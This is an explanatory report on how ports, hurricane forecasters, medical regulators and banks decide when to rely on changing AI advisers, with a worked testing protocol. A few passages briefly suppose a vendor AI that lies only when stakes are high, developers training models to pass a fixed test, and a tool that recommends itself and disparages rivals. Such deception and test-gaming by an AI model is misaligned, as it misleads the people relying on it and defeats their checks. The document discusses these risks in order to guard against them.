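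In three studies reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), people chose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's. They were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it, even slightly. A port could let planners adjust each forecast by up to an hour, a cap that would limit the damage from bad adjustments. This would encourage planners to use the adviser, but it would not help them notice if it got worse.

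People's beliefs about whether an adviser can learn may also affect their trust. In the 2015 studies, participants thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. That belief is reasonable if the adviser is a fixed snapshot, which will keep misreading the same company's date format until somebody intervenes. Telling planners that the developer has fixed a particular fault may help restore their trust, provided it is true and they can see the results.

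### What short online tasks cannot show about professionals

Many participants in these experiments were online workers or students paid a few dollars for an unfamiliar task. In the face experiment, participants took a median of four seconds to make a first judgement. A planner, by contrast, has years of practice, more time, and colleagues who will ask for an explanation when a plan goes wrong.

Logg and colleagues compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 online workers. Both groups guessed a person's weight and estimated the probabilities of three events, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The professionals gave little weight to any advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the online workers' final forecasts were more accurate than the professionals'.

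That result rests on only three events, and the advice about one of them was badly wrong. It gave a 12% chance that the United States would impose sanctions over a cyberattack, which it did two days before the deadline. On the scale used here, the three pieces of advice had an average Brier score of 0.34, so saying 50% each time would have scored better. Three forecasts are far too few to establish that the professionals' reluctance is a harmful habit, though it may well be one. The professionals also differed from the online workers in age and sex, not just expertise, and 67 of the 70 were men.

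Caution may be more useful at work than in an experiment. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that participants who discount advice are using habits from ordinary life, where trusting too easily can do serious harm. An experimenter usually has no reason to mislead participants, but the vendor that owned a shipping line had a reason to mislead the port. Discounting all advice equally is still a crude defence, because people then also benefit less from honest advisers.

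Professionals may also know things that the adviser does not. In most of the experiments with algorithms, people and the algorithm worked from the same information, so researchers could easily work out how much weight the advice deserved. A berth planner, however, can phone the ship's agent. If the planner's estimates then typically miss by 2 hours and the adviser's by 3, the best weight on the adviser is about 0.31 by the precision formula used earlier. A researcher who did not know about the call would probably conclude that the planner was giving the adviser too little weight.

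## How do institutions decide when to rely on a changing AI adviser?

A planner who has just phoned a ship's agent may have good reason to overrule the adviser, but a port can't leave every such decision to the planner on duty. Institutions that depend on changing models usually decide in advance what a model must achieve before people rely on it, which changes require retesting, and when people should stop relying on it. Hurricane forecasters, medical regulators and bank supervisors have answered these questions differently.

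| | What earns reliance | What counts as a change | What withdraws reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane forecasting (US) | Accuracy on past storms, then on live ones | A new or updated model | Forecasters' judgement, and a yearly review of which models to combine |
| Medical devices (US) | The regulator's authorisation | Anything outside a plan that the regulator has approved | An update that fails the plan's tests never reaches patients |
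| Banking (UK) | Validation by people who did not build the model | Any material change to the model or its use | Results outside limits that the bank set beforehand |

### Hurricane forecasters and Google DeepMind's model

Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's track (its path) and intensity (its maximum wind speed). Its forecasters consult many computer models, most of which solve physical equations. Google DeepMind's model instead learned patterns from decades of weather and storm records. In 2025 it produced 50 possible tracks for each storm and used their average as its forecast.

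Norcross (2026), in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI*, describes how the forecasters came to use it. Before the 2025 season, Google let outside experts run the model on past storms. It did well enough for the Center to consider its live forecasts alongside those of many other models, but for most of the season nobody knew how much weight to give them. By October, the Center trusted the model enough that its forecasts encouraged the Center to predict a Category 5 landfall, the highest category, for Hurricane Melissa. (Norcross had a small role in designing how Google presented the model to the public.)

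*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the Center's official results for 2025. It compares models only on forecasts that all of them made, so none is scored on an easier set. The table shows average track errors in nautical miles.

| Hours ahead | Google, Atlantic | Official, Atlantic | Google, eastern Pacific | Official, eastern Pacific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
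| 24 | 26.4 | 31.1 | 27.5 | 27.3 |
| 48 | 41.4 | 49.2 | 38.7 | 41.1 |
| 72 | 66.5 | 81.4 | 45.3 | 52.6 |
| 120 | 173.1 | 168.5 | 87.3 | 111.9 |

The Center also scores a simple baseline that uses only a storm's recent motion and the behaviour of past storms. At 48 hours in the Atlantic, the baseline missed by 191 nautical miles. Google's error was 78% smaller, and the official forecast's was 74% smaller. On intensity, Google's model was slightly better than the official forecast at 48 hours in the Atlantic and slightly worse in the eastern Pacific.

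These figures are less reliable than they look. The five-day Atlantic comparison uses only 59 forecasts, many of them made six hours apart for the same storm, so they share errors just as the port's forecasts for ships on the same day do. It also leaves out the season's first two Atlantic storms, because Google's model was not yet available. A single storm can change a season's average a lot. Melissa alone raised the four-to-seven-day errors of the main American physics model by roughly 20–30%, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). The official forecast was also not independent of Google's, because the forecasters who wrote it could see Google's.

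The model also changed during the period its record covers. Google updated its storm tracker in September 2025, and Local 10 reports that forecasts seemed to improve afterwards. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) says that a later version went into service in October and that the number of scenarios rose from 50 to 1,000 for 2026. The Center treats such changes as a reason to test again. In *NOAA Updates on Science and Technology*, Hogsett and Santos list new and updated Google models to evaluate in 2026, and note that the best model often varies from season to season, partly because models change. Google released the weights of both 2025 versions in August 2026, so researchers can now run them on the same storms.

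The results for 2026 are still preliminary. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that Google's track errors were as much as 30% smaller than the official forecast's at five days. The figures come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, and cover the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) reports that the model was still ahead in mid-October. But NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts only ten named storms in the Atlantic, one of which became a hurricane, so the year adds little evidence about Atlantic hurricanes.

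### Why forecasters still use the other models

AI and physics models make different kinds of errors, as Wallace Hogsett, then the Center's science and operations officer, explains in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. Combining them can therefore cancel some of the errors, for the same reason that a weaker second adviser could help the port. This is one reason not to give all the weight to a single model, even one that has beaten the official forecast two years running.

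The National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models* (2026) lists Google's model as one of six in a simple average of track forecasts. It does not list the model as part of HCCA, a more elaborate blend that weights models by past performance and corrects their biases. The Center doesn't explain the omission, but a short record would be a sensible reason, because weights estimated from few results can produce worse forecasts than equal weights. In early September 2026, HCCA was forecasting intensity better than Google's model.

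For people planning an evacuation, a forecast's steadiness matters as well as its average error. Google's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell in 2026 had the smallest track errors but changed a lot from one run to the next. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Local 10 explains that the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadier forecasts because officials find them easier to act on.

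An adviser's good record on one kind of question may also be poor evidence of its reliability on another. In 2025 the European weather centre's AI model had smaller errors than the official forecast in predicting storm tracks, but showed no skill in predicting intensity (wind speed). A forecaster who used a single overall rating for the model would have trusted it too much on intensity or too little on track.

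Hogsett also urges the public to follow the official forecast because, over many storms, it outperforms any individual model. The 2025 track results don't support that claim. The better reason to follow it is that forecasters have seen every model, keep the official forecast steady, and can notice when a model has gone wrong.

### Medical devices: approving updates before they exist

Hurricane forecasters can adopt a new model whenever they find it useful, but the maker of an AI system that reads scans may need permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to change it. Getting permission for every update would be slow, so the FDA lets makers submit a *predetermined change control plan*. Congress gave the agency explicit authority to allow this in a 2022 law, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals.

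The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan for an AI device include a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the maker can introduce the planned changes without a new application for each one.

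Under the agency's 2024 draft guidance for medical devices, as Ropes & Gray (2024) summarise it, a maker's plan sets the test methods and pass marks for each change in advance. This stops the maker from choosing a favourable test after seeing how an update performs.

Suppose the port's vendor wanted to retrain the adviser every quarter, and the port agreed to accept any version that got at least 176 of 200 new ships right. A version as accurate as the old one, at 90%, would fail about one time in seven, and a version that was right only 85% of the time would pass about as often. A higher pass mark would let through fewer poor versions but reject more good ones, and only a longer test would reduce both mistakes. The port would also need a separate pass mark for container ships, because an update can raise average accuracy while adding errors where nobody checks.

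King & Spalding, describing the same draft, says a plan should contain only a few specific changes that the maker can verify. Changes outside the plan still need FDA review, according to StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*.

A plan that describes changes in advance suits a company that controls its own model. A vendor that builds on another developer's language model can promise to test each new version, but it can't describe in advance what the developer will change. Its plan could cover changes to its own prompts and data feeds, but a new underlying model would need a fresh review.

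### Banks: validation by someone else

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan and how much capital to hold against losses. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, set out what it expects of them in *Model risk management principles for banks*. The principles took effect in May 2024 and apply to banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models.

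A bank must keep a list of its models and rank them by how much harm they could do, so that the most important get the closest scrutiny. People independent of the developers then validate each model by examining its design, data and results. Once the model is in use, the bank checks its results against limits set beforehand. If the results fall outside those limits, the bank may have to adjust the model's output, restrict its use or replace it.

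A bank that buys a model from a vendor still has these duties. It must satisfy itself that the vendor's validation meets the bank's own standards, and it must check the model against the bank's own outcomes. The port could do the same. A vendor's report of 95% accuracy at other ports would be a reason to try the adviser, but the port would still decide how to use it based on the adviser's record with the port's own 200 ships.

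Independent validation is most useful when outcomes come slowly. A bank may wait five years to learn whether borrowers repay, but a validator can discover this week that the training data left out a recession. A validator can see much less of a language model's design, so the bank has to rely more on tests of the model's answers. Validation also takes time and skilled staff. If it takes three months and the model lasts twelve, a quarter of the model's life is over before the bank decides whether to use it.

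### Assessors inside AI companies

A customer can test a model's answers but can't see how the developer trained it or what the developer's internal monitoring found. Two developers have recently let outsiders see some of this. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to examiners who work inside banks. It can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

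OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These terms affect how much a customer can learn. A redaction may hide the example that worried the assessors, so readers need to know at least what kind of evidence is missing. Delays matter because models don't last long. If a model is used for a year, a report that appears three months late misses a quarter of that time. When the scope is agreed in advance, a report may leave out a topic only because nobody looked at it.

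Embedded assessors could help detect a vendor that lies only when the stakes are high, which the port can't do from its own record. Their access to training and internal tests gives them a better chance of finding signs of this. But METR won't check predictions about bulk carriers, so the port would still have to do that itself. A favourable report on one version would apply to the next only as far as the two are alike.

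### Public records of reliability

Most customers can't send staff into an AI company, and few will keep records as carefully as a bank. Forethought proposes a public tool to do some of this work for them. It would collect and date a person's or organisation's past statements and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. AI systems would check the factual claims against primary sources, the predictions against events, and the promises against what the speaker then did. Readers would see a rating for each kind of statement and could examine the method. The tool might also show that someone is reliable on one topic but keeps overpromising on another.

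Vague statements are hard to score, and Forethought's best guess is to average the score over their plausible meanings. Suppose a vendor announces that a ship "may be a bit late". The tool might give 70% of the weight to "more than one hour late" and 30% to "more than six hours late". If the ship comes three hours late, only the first meaning is true, so the claim scores 0.7. The vendor can't pick whichever meaning turned out to be true, but somebody still has to choose the weights.

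When people disagree about what is true, Forethought would let users choose which sources to trust, or mark the claim as controversial. Letting users choose keeps the tool usable, but two readers could then see different ratings for the same speaker, each rating confirming what that reader already thought.

The tool would also have to deal with gaming. Forethought suggests tracking deleted claims and rewarding interesting ones. For its related tests of AI systems, it also suggests changing the methods from time to time so that developers can't train for a fixed test. The port could do this by changing some of its audit questions each month. That would make results somewhat harder to compare over time, so it should also keep a fixed set of questions.

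Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars. It expects the social problems to be harder, because unreliable speakers would have reason to attack the tool or build rivals to it, and some might sue.

### When early trust becomes hard to lose

A trusted tool can also cause problems if it doesn't deserve that trust, a risk Forethought calls *trust lock-in*. People adopt tools they trust, and they trust tools that many others have adopted. A mediocre early tool could therefore keep its position after better ones appear, especially if it recommends itself and criticizes its rivals. Someone with an agenda could also build a tool that only looks neutral.

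At the port, this could happen without bad intent. If the planners ask only one adviser, after two years it will have thousands of scored answers and its rivals will have none, so renewing its contract will look like the safe choice. Asking the adviser to compare products would make this worse.

Forethought proposes tools that outsiders can audit, so that people can settle disputes about trust with evidence. It also suggests that organisations with good incentives but little money should focus on publishing evaluations, which may cost less than building rival tools. Because some tool will always come first, it doesn't conclude that people should delay adoption.

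The warning is an argument about the future rather than a report of a measured case. Hurricane forecasting gives some reason for hope. Forecasters had relied on physics models for decades, but they came to trust a new one within a season. The Center scored it on the same storms as the established models, so its advantage was easy to see.

### A protocol for the port authority

The port can combine parts of these arrangements. It should begin by using a fixed snapshot of the model instead of an alias, so that new answers come from the same weights as the answers in its record. The port would then go without improvements until it had tested them. A fixed snapshot also doesn't protect against faults in the developer's servers or changes to tools and instructions outside the model.

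The port should then log every question, including those the adviser declined, and note which snapshot received it. Planners should write down their own guess before they see the adviser's. Without these guesses, the port can't tell whether the adviser improves on its planners or merely agrees with them. Storage costs almost nothing, and at 30 seconds a ship, the guesses for five ships a day would take about two and a half minutes.

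When a new version comes out, the port should run it alongside the old one. Both versions get the same questions about ships that have not yet arrived, but the planners see only the old version's answers. Once the ships arrive, the port can count how many wrong answers the update corrected and how many right answers it got wrong.

Sixty days' notice allows a test on about 300 ships. If the versions disagree on 13% of them, as they did on the old questions, there will be about 39 disagreements. The difference between the versions could easily be luck unless one is right in at least 27 of those 39, which would make it at least 5 percentage points more accurate across all 300 ships. The port can get a longer test by starting when the new version is released instead of waiting for the old one's retirement notice.

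Silent running means paying for two advisers, and it delays any benefit from the new version. If the new version is 3 percentage points more accurate, waiting for 300 ships leads to about nine more mistakes than switching at once. The comparison can also be unfair. If the old version warns of a delay and planners prevent it, the old version is scored as wrong, and a new version that missed the danger is scored as right. The log should mark such ships so that the port can leave them out of the comparison or judge them separately.

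### How much authority should the adviser have?

The port should give the adviser authority over particular kinds of question instead of trusting or distrusting it as a whole. Suppose an ordinary mistake costs €1,000 and a check costs €60 of a planner's time. The adviser is wrong about 4% of container ships, so accepting its answer costs €40 per ship on average, less than a check. It is wrong about 28% of bulk carriers, which makes the expected cost €280, so those answers are worth checking. (This assumes that checks catch every mistake. If they catch only half, they still pay for bulk carriers.)

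| Question | Evidence so far | What the adviser may do |
|---|---|---|
| Container ships | 144 of 150 right | Its answer goes into the berth plan, and planners check one in ten |
| Bulk carriers | 36 of 50 right | A planner sees its answer and decides |
| Gas tankers | No serious error in 200 answers of all kinds | A person checks every answer |
| Ships unlike any in the record | None | Planners decide alone, and the port records its answer |

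The one-in-ten check on container ships exists because the adviser's error rate on them is uncertain. Checking is worthwhile once that rate exceeds 6%. The adviser was right on 144 of 150, but its true error rate could be as high as 8.5%. The disadvantage of the whole scheme is that somebody has to classify each ship before it arrives, and unusual ships may look routine.

A new version shouldn't get all of this authority at once. If the silent test shows new errors on container ships, planners should check every container ship until the port has enough results to stop checking. At five ships a day, that could easily take a month or two.

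### When should the port test again?

The port should re-test the adviser after any announced change to its model, instructions, tools or data feeds. The port should also investigate when the running total of errors reaches the limit of 30 set earlier, or when 10 or more of the last 20 ships are unusual.

To catch unannounced changes, the port can ask the same 50 old questions every week and count how many answers differ from the adviser's original ones. It can do this without waiting for ships to arrive, because it only needs to compare the answers with each other, not with what happened. Suppose the port treats five or more differences in a week as a warning. If an unchanged adviser gives a different answer 2% of the time, a false alarm would occur only about once in six years. If a silent update changed 13% of the answers, the test would detect it in any given week about 80% of the time.

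The weekly test would probably miss a fault that affects one request in a hundred, and a changed answer may be better than the old one. The error total alone should give a false alarm about every six months. If planners respond to each alarm by checking all ships for a fortnight, they will make about 70 extra checks, costing €4,200. A port that finds this too expensive can raise the limit and accept slower detection.

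### What if the adviser disappears?

The port needs a fallback that it has already used. Models can become unavailable for reasons that no contract covers, as Anthropic's two most advanced did for 19 days in June 2026. The port could ask a second adviser, from another developer, about one ship a day. After a year it would have about 365 scored answers, enough to tell an adviser that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time. This would also reduce lock-in, because the port would have a track record for a rival.

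A second adviser won't help if it fails in the same cases as the first, so the planners should also work one day a month without any adviser. If they are right 84% of the time alone and 90% with advice, this would lead to about one extra mistake every three months. Those days would keep the planners in practice and let the port measure how much the adviser currently improves their decisions.

### When testing takes longer than the model lasts

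For gas tankers, collecting the 3,000 answers the protocol required before dropping the human check would take longer than recent Claude models have lasted. Each replacement model would reset the count to zero, or close to it.

Ten similar ports that used the same snapshot could collect 3,000 answers in 60 days. They would have to agree on what counts as a serious error and share records that their customers may consider confidential. If the same storm hit all ten ports, their answers would also provide less evidence than 3,000 independent ones. An adviser that works well at nine of the ports could still fail at the tenth. A port could instead run its own copy of a model with downloadable weights, which would give it time to finish the test, but by the end it might be using a much weaker model than its neighbours.

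The cheapest solution is probably to make the serious error harmless. The port could keep the tugs and fire crew on call until someone has confirmed the tanker's position by radio. If that costs €200 a ship, the port still keeps €300 of the €500 that the adviser saves. The check would still work on the day a new model arrives, when the adviser's track record is least informative.
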